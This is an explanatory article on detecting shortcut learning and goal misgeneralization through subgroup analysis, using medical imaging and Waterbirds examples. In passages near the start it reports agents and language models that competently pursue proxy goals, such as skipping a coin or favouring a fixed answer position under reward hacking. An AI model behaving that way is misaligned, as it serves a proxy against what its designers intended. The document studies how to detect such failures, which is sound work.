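# Using subgroup analysis to detect models that learned the wrong target

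## What it means for a model to learn the wrong target

Subgroup analysis tests a machine-learning model by splitting the test cases into groups and comparing the model's performance across them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, describes a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest x-rays. The model did far better on images that also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. It seems the model had partly learned to recognise the treatment instead of the disease, which made it weakest on patients who had not yet been treated.

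The *intended target* is whatever the designers want a model to detect, predict or pursue, here the collapsed lung. A *proxy* is a different feature or goal that correlates with the intended target in the training data, here the drain. The images alone don't determine which is which. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder", and the same model might suit a hospital that wanted to detect drains.

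### A wrong cue and a wrong goal

*Shortcut learning* is a model's reliance on a proxy that works on the training and test data but fails elsewhere. For example, an image classifier may label cows correctly when they stand on grass but fail when one stands on a beach, because it learned to use the grass as a cue. Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually using the smell of the paint. The phenomenon is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expression.

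A neural network can learn the wrong target because training favours any feature that sorts the training examples correctly. For example, a classifier can identify most cows by the grass around them. More data does not necessarily help, since most cows in a very large collection of photographs will still be on grass.

*Goal misgeneralization* is the corresponding failure in an agent, a system that takes actions in an environment. Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores what they do. An agent with this failure stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one, an agent was trained on a game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the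 agent ran skilfully past it to the end.

They also defined "stays competent" formally. An agent's path τ through the new environment can be explained as the behaviour of an agent pursuing some reward function, or as the output of a device, a mechanism with no goal. The path has probability p_agt(τ) under the first explanation and p_dev(τ) under the second. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average over its paths, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). An agent that walks into a wall and stays there does not meet the second condition, so it has failed in capability.

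Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition to any learning system and added the requirement that the model still have, in the new setting, the capabilities needed for the intended goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. They define a goal as a task that the model's behaviour accomplishes well in a given setting, and do not require that the model represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it. During training, the same behaviour may accomplish several goals.

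A classifier with a shortcut uses the wrong cue, while an agent that misgeneralizes its goal pursues the wrong goal competently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes goal misgeneralization as involving a shortcut reward function. It is hard to tell whether a classifier's wrong answer comes from a lack of ability or from aiming at the wrong thing. We can separate the two in an agent, because its skill roughly corresponds to its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal to the reward it behaves as if it were maximising. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas one that has broken down causes only accidents through incompetence.

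There is some evidence that, at least in toy settings, talk of an agent's "goal" outside training describes a real regularity in its behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave maze agents pairs of objects that the agents had never had to choose between. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

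In language models, a wrong cue can be hard to distinguish from a wrong goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose multiple-choice training questions had the right answer in position A, and which came to pursue that position. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent on factual questions, which carried a particular text cue and typically called for a web search, and on mathematics questions, which called for running code. When the experimenters attached the cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. Either failure could be described as learning a wrong cue or a wrong goal. The distinction matters little to a tester, who in both cases needs questions on which the proxy and the target call for different responses.

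### Why training and ordinary testing let the proxy through

In both failures, the proxy and the target agree on nearly all of the training set. A case is *aligned* if the proxy and the intended target require the same output, and *conflicting* if they require different outputs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate the distinction for agents with a mouse that must find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. Formally, a maze is aligned if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training in such a maze can never discourage a mouse from heading for the corner. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is conflicting, because some policy that is ideal for reaching the corner does badly at reaching the cheese.

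The agreement does not have to be perfect, as a short calculation from the same paper shows. Suppose the reward is scaled so that the best conceivable result in any maze is 1 and the worst is 0, and let α be the share of conflicting mazes in training. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the aligned mazes and at most 1 in each conflicting one, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within some margin ε of it. If α ≤ ε, training can produce the corner-seeking mouse. With 1% conflicting mazes and a margin of 2%, for example, the result could be a mouse that ignores the cheese.

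This shows only that the wrong outcome is possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly shows that an agent trained in environments that are ambiguous between two widely divergent goals may optimise the unintended one once it leaves them. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn fairly often, because a proxy may rely on simpler features than the target or may bring reward more frequently.

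Developers normally check a model on a held-out test set, which they make by shuffling their data and setting some of it aside before training. This is a good way to catch a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it can miss a model that follows the proxy. A random split gives the test set roughly the same make-up as the original collection. If 96% of the collection is aligned cases, roughly 96% of the test set will be too, and a model that follows the proxy will score about as well on the test as it did in training.

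Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could solve this problem in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three work on a test set with the same layout, so the test score can't show which one the network uses. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location.

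The FDA, which oversees medical devices in the United States, warns in draft guidance from January 2025 about *confounders*, variables related to both the input and the label that can create a misleading association between them. Its examples include a data set in which every diseased patient was imaged on the same instrument, and photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, with a ruler in the frame. The agency notes that the spurious correlation is particularly hard to identify if the validation data contain the same confounders.

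In the stars-and-moons data, the shortcut always matched the label, so researchers could find it only by making new pictures. But in the chest x-ray data, some patients with a collapsed lung had no drain, and the test set already included their images. Subgroup analysis depends on cases like these, where the shortcut and the label disagree.

### Subgroups and scores

A *subgroup*, also called a stratum or slice, is a subset of test cases that share a property. The property may describe the patient (age, sex) or the recording (hospital, scanner), or it may be something visible in the image, such as a drain.

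The measures that testers compare between subgroups are easiest to explain with an invented example. Of 1,000 chest x-rays, 100 show a collapsed lung. Of those 100 patients, 70 have a drain and 30 do not. Of the other 900, 10 have a drain for some other reason and 890 have none. A very crude model gives every image with a drain a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0, and it reports a collapsed lung whenever the score is 1.

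| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Test cases that share a property | The 80 images with a drain |
| Aligned cases | Proxy and target call for the same output | 70 collapsed with a drain + 890 not collapsed without one = 960 |
| Conflicting cases | Proxy and target call for different outputs | 30 collapsed without a drain + 10 not collapsed with one = 40 |
| Prevalence | Share of cases in a group that are truly positive | 100 of 1,000, or 10%; among images with a drain, 70 of 80, or 87.5% |
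| Sensitivity | Share of true positives the model catches | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Specificity | Share of true negatives the model clears | 890 of 900, or 98.9% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, ties counting half | 0.84 |

The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how often a model scores an image of a collapsed lung higher than an image of one that is not collapsed, counting ties as half. With 100 images of the first kind and 900 of the second, there are 90,000 possible pairs. The crude model scores the collapsed lung higher in 62,300 of them, lower in 300, and the same in 27,400. Its AUROC is therefore (62,300 + 13,700) / 90,000, or 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The measure is popular because it does not depend on the threshold the developer sets for raising an alarm.

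This model contains no information about lungs at all. It is still right on 960 images out of 1,000.

### Two reasons to split a test set

Many people who split a test set want to know whether a model serves every group equally well. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. The question is about fairness, but *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities.

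The other reason to compare subgroups, and the one discussed here, is to infer what the model has learned. The tester treats the pattern of successes and failures as evidence about the cue or goal behind them. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists subgroup comparison among the methods for detecting shortcuts, but notes that it needs labelled subgroups and works best on large samples.

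The same subgroup results can be used to check whether a model is fair and whether it relies on a shortcut, but a model may fail one check and pass the other. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, examined a skin-disease model that served older patients less well because it was considerably less sensitive to acne in them. When they varied how much information about age the model encoded, this inequality did not change systematically, so a shortcut through age did not appear to be the cause. Conversely, if drains are equally common among men and women with collapsed lungs, a model that looks for drains may perform identically on both sexes and so pass a fairness check by sex.

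The two uses therefore call for different splits. A fairness check starts from the groups of people to whom the developer owes good performance. To find out what a model has learned, the tester starts from a suspected proxy and looks for a split that separates cases where the proxy agrees with the intended target from cases where they conflict. The FDA's draft mixes the two kinds of split with little comment. It suggests subgroups by sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, and also by geographic site and data collection equipment. The last two are the natural splits for detecting a model that has learned to recognise a hospital or a scanner.

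Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know when subgroup analysis would catch a model that had learned the wrong target and when it would miss one.

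## How an average score hides a proxy and how splitting reveals it

The accuracy of a model on a test set is an average over the subgroups in it. If subgroup g holds a share w_g of the cases, and the model is right on a fraction A_g of them, the overall accuracy is

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_kA_k,

where the shares add up to 1. When accuracy in one subgroup drops, the overall figure drops by the same amount multiplied by that subgroup's share. A model can therefore fail on every case in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the test set and lose only two percentage points overall.

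In an invented test set of 10,000 chest scans, 1,000 show a collapsed lung, and 800 of those also show a drain. Of the 9,000 scans without a collapse, 90 show a drain placed for another reason. A model that detects only drains, like the crude model described earlier, is right on 800 + 8,910 = 9,710 scans, an accuracy of 97.1%.

Only 290 scans, or 2.9% of the total, show a drain without the disease or the disease without a drain. The detector gets all of these wrong and everything else right, so the formula gives 0.971 × 1 + 0.029 × 0 = 0.971. A model that relied on the lungs and was right 96% of the time in every subgroup would score lower, so a developer choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the drain detector.

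Sensitivity gives a better hint because it covers only the 1,000 collapsed lungs. The detector misses all 200 that have no drain, so its sensitivity is 80%. Its specificity is 99% (8,910 out of 9,000). But a developer could easily attribute the misses to some collapses being small and hard to see.

The AUROC is a weighted sum too, but over pairs of scans.

| Collapsed lung in the pair | Other scan in the pair | Share of pairs | Detector's score on such pairs (a tie counts half) |
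|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 79.2% | 1 |
| No drain | No drain | 19.8% | 0.5 |
| Drain | Drain | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| No drain | Drain | 0.2% | 0 |

The overall AUROC is 0.895, which looks respectable. Most of it comes from pairs in which the sick patient has a drain and the healthy one does not, because the detector always ranks the sick patient higher in these pairs. When the scans are split by whether they show a drain, the detector gives every scan within a group the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 in each group.

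The subgroup weights in an average score come from the test set, and they can change when the model goes into use. In an emergency department that scans patients before treating them, perhaps only 100 of 1,000 collapsed lungs would have a drain. If nothing else changed, the detector's sensitivity would be 10% and its AUROC 0.545. Its accuracy would still be 90.1%, but a model that never reported a collapse would get 90%.

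An average can also hide a difference in the features a model uses. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared neural networks with ten radiologists on 720 breast-screening exams blurred to varying degrees. On soft tissue lesions, blurring hurt the networks but not the radiologists, which suggests that the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored. On microcalcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium, blurring hurt both. Pooling the two kinds of lesion would have hidden this difference. The paper relates this to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

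### Crossing the label with the proxy

In the invented test set, comparing accuracy on scans with and without a drain is a misleading way to test whether the detector relies on drains. The detector is right on 800 of the 890 scans with a drain (89.9%) and on 8,910 of the 9,110 without (97.8%). A tester would conclude that it works better on scans without a drain, although it missed every collapsed lung in those scans.

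The comparison fails because each half mixes cases where the proxy agrees with the label and cases where it conflicts. Among the scans without a drain, 8,910 easy successes hide 200 failures. To separate the two kinds of cases, the tester has to split by both the label and the proxy, which gives four cells.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Collapsed lung** | 800 scans, aligned: 100% right | 200 scans, conflicting: 0% right |
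| **No collapse** | 90 scans, conflicting: 0% right | 8,910 scans, aligned: 100% right |

The top row shows the model's sensitivity with and without a drain, and the bottom row shows its specificity. A model that relied only partly on drains would show a weaker version of the same pattern. It would miss collapses more often when there is no drain and raise false alarms more often when there is one.

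Some test sets lack one of the four combinations of disease and proxy. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) built three test sets, each with 300 scans that showed a collapsed lung and 300 that did not. All the scans with a collapsed lung showed a drain in the first set, none did in the second, and half did in the third. None of the scans without a collapsed lung showed a drain. A model that detected only drains would have an AUROC of 1 on the first set, 0.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third, so comparing the three scores would expose it. But these sets can't measure how often a drain causes a false alarm, because that requires scans with a drain and no collapsed lung.

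### Splitting by something related to the proxy

Testers often have no record of which patients had a chest drain, but they usually know each patient's age and sex, and perhaps which department ordered the scan. They can split the results by one of these instead if it correlates closely enough with having a drain among patients with a collapsed lung.

Let d_A and d_B be the shares of collapsed lungs that have a drain in groups A and B. The pure drain detector catches exactly the collapsed lungs with drains, so its sensitivity is d_A in group A and d_B in group B, and the gap is d_A − d_B. If the two rates are equal, as they may be for men and women, the gap is zero and the split doesn't reveal the proxy.

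The same reasoning works for a model that relies on drains only in part. Suppose it catches a share s₁ of the collapsed lungs with a drain and s₀ of those without, whichever group the patient is in. Its sensitivity in group A is d_A s₁ + (1 − d_A) s₀, and likewise for B. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap between A and B = (d_A − d_B) × (s₁ − s₀).

The tester wants to find the gap s₁ − s₀, but measures a smaller gap unless every patient in one group has a drain and no patient in the other does. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the invented test set, for the pure detector and for a model that catches 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 65% of those without.

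| How the tester splits the collapsed lungs | Drain rates in the two groups | Gap for the pure detector | Gap for the partial one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain or no drain | 100% and 0% | 100 points | 30 points |
| Ward or emergency department | 95% and 57.5% | 37.5 points | 11.3 points |
| Over or under 65 | 82% and 78% | 4 points | 1.2 points |
| Men or women | 80% and 80% | 0 | 0 |

With a few hundred patients in each group, a tester could not distinguish a gap of one point from chance.

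Mistakes in the drain labels shrink the gap in the same way. Suppose an annotator mislabels 10% of the scans with a drain and 10% of the scans without one. Of the 1,000 collapsed lungs, the annotator marks 740 as having a drain, and 720 of them do. The annotator marks the other 260 as having none, but 80 of them do. The true drain rates in the two groups are then 97.3% and 30.8%, so the pure drain detector shows a gap of 66.5 points instead of 100. The gap shrinks this much because few of the collapsed lungs lack a drain, so even a modest error rate among the many that have one adds a large share of mislabeled scans to the smaller group.

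Epidemiologists have the same problem when they misjudge which study participants were exposed. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, such errors usually shrink the estimated effect if they are equally common in people with and without the disease.

A tester who knows the drain rates can recover the original 30-point gap by dividing the 11.25-point gap between ward and emergency patients by 0.375, the difference in their drain rates. The division also multiplies any random error in the measured gap by about 2.7. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) derives a similar correction for fairness measures. That correction requires the true and recorded group sizes and the error rates of the labels.

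The correction assumes that the model's sensitivity is the same across groups for patients with the same drain status. But scans from an emergency department might be blurrier, for example, which would lower sensitivity there with or without a drain. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) analyses this problem for lending data in which the analyst infers people's race from where they live. Approval rates may differ between neighbourhoods even among people of the same race, which adds a separate bias to the measured disparity. In the hospital example, the extra difference in sensitivity could widen the gap or cancel it.

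### The Waterbirds experiments

The standard demonstration that an average can hide a proxy uses a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), landbirds on land make up 73% of the training set, waterbirds on water 22%, landbirds on water 4%, and waterbirds on land 1%. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

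In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so even the rare combinations have enough images to measure accuracy. The researchers calculated the average by weighting each cell's accuracy by its share of the training data, using the formula at the start of this discussion. They also reported *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any cell. Current work such as *SAGE* (2026) still uses this measure.

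A standard network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A failure of that size barely changes the average because waterbirds on land make up only about 1.2% of its weight. An accuracy of 6.7% on them would lower the average by just 1.1 points.

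The researchers also trained a network with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises error in the worst cell instead of average error. After one pass, this network scored 93.2% on average and 86.0% in the worst cell. Comparing only the averages would slightly favour the other network, which was wrong about nearly every image in one cell.

Some of the original gap came from faults in the dataset. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported that some landbirds were labeled "waterbird" and some background photographs already contained birds. After the labels were fixed and those images removed, a standard network scored 80.8% in the worst group and 94.0% on average. The faults may not explain the whole improvement over 60%, since results also vary with the details of training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious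 Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), a standard network scored 73.8% on images made by the original procedure.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether a network that fails on the conflicting images has learned anything about birds, by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. They then trained a network on data with no conflicting images. It scored 38.4% in the worst group on the ordinary test images and 94% on the grey ones. These networks, pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, could recognise the birds well enough but relied too heavily on the background. A low score in a conflicting cell thus means that the model tends to follow the proxy when it conflicts with the target, though it may still have learned the target.

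This finding suggested a remedy that takes little compute: retraining only the network's final layer on a small set of images with all four cells equally represented. It worked very well on Waterbirds, but *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) points out that in published comparisons the same method came first on Waterbirds and second-last on another benchmark, NICO++. The paper considers Waterbirds a valid test, so the results probably differ because the datasets pose different problems. A model that passes the Waterbirds test might still rely on a proxy other than the background.

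Newer models still have this weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images to text. Without training on Waterbirds, they averaged 74.5% and 72.4% but scored about 51% in the worst group. Simple classifiers built on the two models and trained without conflicting images scored 24.5% and 21.9% in that group. Zaazou and Thomas raised these figures above 90% by first training the models to represent an object the same way on many random backgrounds. *SpurLens* (2025) reports gaps on Waterbirds in every multimodal language model it examined, but cautions that such models may make mistakes because the pasted images look unnatural rather than because of the background.

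The worst cell need not be a conflicting one. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrected 500 wrong answers that a language model able to process images had given about whether a bird lives on land or water, then tested the model on other pictures of the same species. With one editing method, which updates the model's parameters directly, accuracy was 85.2% overall, 80.6% for water birds on land, and 60.9% in the worst cell, water birds on water. A model that treated a water background as a sign of a water bird would show the reverse pattern. Worst-group accuracy alone would not have revealed the direction of the effect. The edits may have taught the model the opposite association, because the corrections came from images it had first got wrong, many of which may have shown birds on the unexpected background.

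### What the test data must contain

To catch a proxy by splitting, a tester needs a record of the proxy or of something that closely tracks it. Waterbirds has such a record because its creators chose the backgrounds. In the chest x-ray studies, people had to label the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a radiologist, while Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used two data science students with no experience of medical imaging. The students worked independently, then reviewed the images they disagreed on and discarded those they could not settle. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to label the backgrounds of the bird images in the editing experiment.

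There is some evidence that a close correlate of the proxy is good enough for forming subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues also used celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the target and sex as the proxy. They ran group DRO with "wearing lipstick" in place of sex, and added four attributes unrelated to the proxy. Accuracy on the worst of the original cells was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the sex labels and 37.8% for a standard network. The experiment tested training rather than detection, but both depend on grouping together the cases where the proxy and target conflict.

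The test set must also contain conflicting cases that the model has not trained on. The standard network, fully trained on Waterbirds, classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so splitting its training results would have revealed nothing. Reserving a random fifth of those images for testing would have provided about 11 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this shortage by creating more images of them. They could not create more examples for a sentence dataset they also studied, so they moved half of it into the validation and test sets to get enough examples of the rare groups. Sometimes a group has no examples. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) used medical images in which coloured patches appeared only in benign cases, so the experimenters had to add patches to malignant ones.

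Finally, the labels must be right, especially in the small cells. Suppose that 1% of the scans with no collapse in the invented test set are wrongly labelled as collapsed. About 89 of the 8,910 healthy scans without a drain would then be counted as collapsed lungs without a drain, increasing that cell from 200 to 289. A perfect model would correctly report no collapse on those 89 scans, but the tester would count them as errors. Its measured sensitivity would be 69% without a drain and almost 100% with one, so it would wrongly appear to rely on drains.

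Label errors can also hide a model's reliance on a proxy. The labels in both of the chest x-ray collections that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used came from software that reads radiology reports. If such software missed 100 of the 200 collapsed lungs without a drain, those scans would be labeled healthy, and the drain detector's wrong answers on them would count as correct. Its measured accuracy would rise from 97.1% to 98.1%.

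## Medical-imaging cases where splitting the test set exposed a shortcut

### Traces of treatment in the image

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain shortcut in a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model was a DenseNet-121, a common image-recognition network, which John Zech had trained to reproduce the well-known CheXNet system. Its overall AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result.

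A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. To measure the effect, Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether they had a drain, and the team scored the model on each group.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 | |
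| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alarms that are correct. Any model's alarms are correct more often in a group where the disease is more common, so a difference in this value is weak evidence of a shortcut. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so the gap in AUROC is stronger evidence. In an emergency department, the lower AUROC matters more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

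The gap of 0.17 is what we would expect from a model that partly relied on drains, but other factors could have contributed. The researchers expected better results on scans with drains partly because such scans were more common and had more accurate labels. Collapsed lungs without a drain may also be smaller and harder to see. In the same paper, a hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Differences like these can produce a gap even when a model uses no proxy. The researchers did not report how often the model raised a false alarm on scans that showed a drain but no collapsed lung.

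The published figures are not quite consistent either. If the team had compared both groups with the same scans of healthy lungs, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, instead of the reported 0.87. They may have used different comparison scans for the two groups, which could explain part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the test under tighter control. They trained new networks on CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest x-rays, and tested them on the three sets described earlier, in which all, half or none of the 300 collapsed lungs had a drain. They also tested the networks on NIH images, for which they had Oakden-Rayner's drain labels. These are the average AUROCs of networks trained on 24,000 images:

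| Collapsed lungs with a drain | CheXpert test images | NIH test images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 |

This time the CheXpert figures are consistent, since 0.81 is the average of 0.85 and 0.77. The gap also appeared in two collections where different people labelled the drains, so one labeller's habits are unlikely to explain it. On CheXpert, increasing the training data from 4,000 to 24,000 images improved scores on all three sets but only narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.08.

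When no collapsed lung had a drain, the networks still scored well above the 0.5 that a pure drain detector would get, so they had learned something about lungs as well. The researchers also mention preliminary results from mammography, where performance fell similarly when they removed a different shortcut, the text on the image stating the view.

Some models do well on the same kind of split. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial chest x-ray model on 2,557 studies from clinics and hospitals in Australia and the United States. Three specialist chest radiologists classified each pneumothorax as simple or tension, the more dangerous kind, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest. They also recorded drains, fractures or removed ribs, and air under the skin. Notes on the images showed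 whether the patient was upright.

The overall AUROC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax. The researchers then ran a *non-inferiority* test, which checks whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.05, the model's performance in every subgroup was non-inferior to its performance on the whole test set.

The overall score is itself good evidence against a serious drain problem. Suppose a fifth of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain and the model ranked all the others perfectly. Its AUROC on that fifth would still have to be at least 1 − 0.019/0.2, or about 0.905, to give 0.981 overall. It could score as low as the NIH model's 0.77 only if fewer than about one in twelve collapsed lungs had no drain. (This assumes that the comparison scans are the same for both groups.)

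However, a margin of 0.05 is wide for a model this accurate. A subgroup with an AUROC of 0.94 would fall within it, though the model would misrank about three times as many pairs there as it did overall. Comparing a subgroup with the whole test set also understates gaps, because the whole set includes the subgroup. The CheXpert networks scored 0.04 lower on images without drains than on the mixed set, which is within the margin, but the gap between images with and without drains was twice as large.

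Harrison.ai sells the model and presents the study on its website as evidence for its products, which it used to market as Annalise.ai, so it has an interest in the result. But Oakden-Rayner co-wrote the study, and few people would have been better placed to recognise a drain problem. The study is good evidence that this model does not depend heavily on drains, but it doesn't rule out a small dependence.

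In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) compare drains with the ink marks that dermatologists make next to skin lesions, as both are traces of medical care. They consider this type of bias particularly harmful in automated diagnosis because a treatment such as a drain would not yet be in place when a doctor needed the diagnosis.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how gentian violet, an ink surgeons use to mark skin, affected a melanoma-detection neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. According to the medical news site Healio, in *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the markings raised the network's melanoma scores, so it flagged more harmless moles as cancer and its specificity fell significantly.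 Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that adding ink to an image could reverse the network's classification.

Adding ink beside a mole is a stronger test than splitting a test set because the mole itself stays the same. Collapsed lungs with and without drains belong to different patients, who may differ in many other ways. The ink experiment also includes cases with the proxy but not the disease, which the chest x-ray studies lacked.

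The reason the ink had this effect is less clear. Doctors are more likely to mark a lesion that worries them, so the training images may have contained more ink around melanomas, and the network may have learned to associate the two. It might also have processed the violet ink as if it were skin pigment. In either case the network's output depended on something other than the lesion, but only the first explanation involves a proxy learned from the training data.

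### Hospitals and scanners as cues

Medical images also contain signs of where they were taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest x-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 images from a hospital network in Indiana for a separate test. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

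A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set. Within each hospital, it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

The combined AUROC can be higher than the AUROC at either hospital because it also includes pairs of images from different hospitals. In roughly 73% of all pairs, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the patient without it was at the NIH. A model that only recognised the hospital would rank every one of these pairs correctly. The researchers confirmed this with a rule that ignored the image and used its hospital's pneumonia rate as the score, which had an AUROC of 0.861. The published scores imply that the trained network also ranked nearly all of that 73% correctly.

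Recognising the hospital doesn't help rank two patients from the same hospital, so the scores of 0.805 and 0.733 are better measures of what the network had learned about pneumonia. The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, which showed that the cue was easy to learn. The network used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the x-ray to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

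The split alone does not prove that the network used the hospital as a cue. The two hospitals had different kinds of patients, and the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. So the researchers controlled the pneumonia rates in an experiment. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

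| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely pneumonia was tied to one hospital, the better the network scored on new images from the same two hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the imbalance led the network to rely on which hospital an image came from. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the difference between the first and third rows on the combined test is far too large to be due to chance.

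The original network scored 0.815 in Indiana, slightly higher than its score within either of the hospitals it had trained on. Its score on the combined test set was 0.931 because there it had the advantage of comparing patients from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. It didn't have that advantage in Indiana, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show that the network became worse in a new place.

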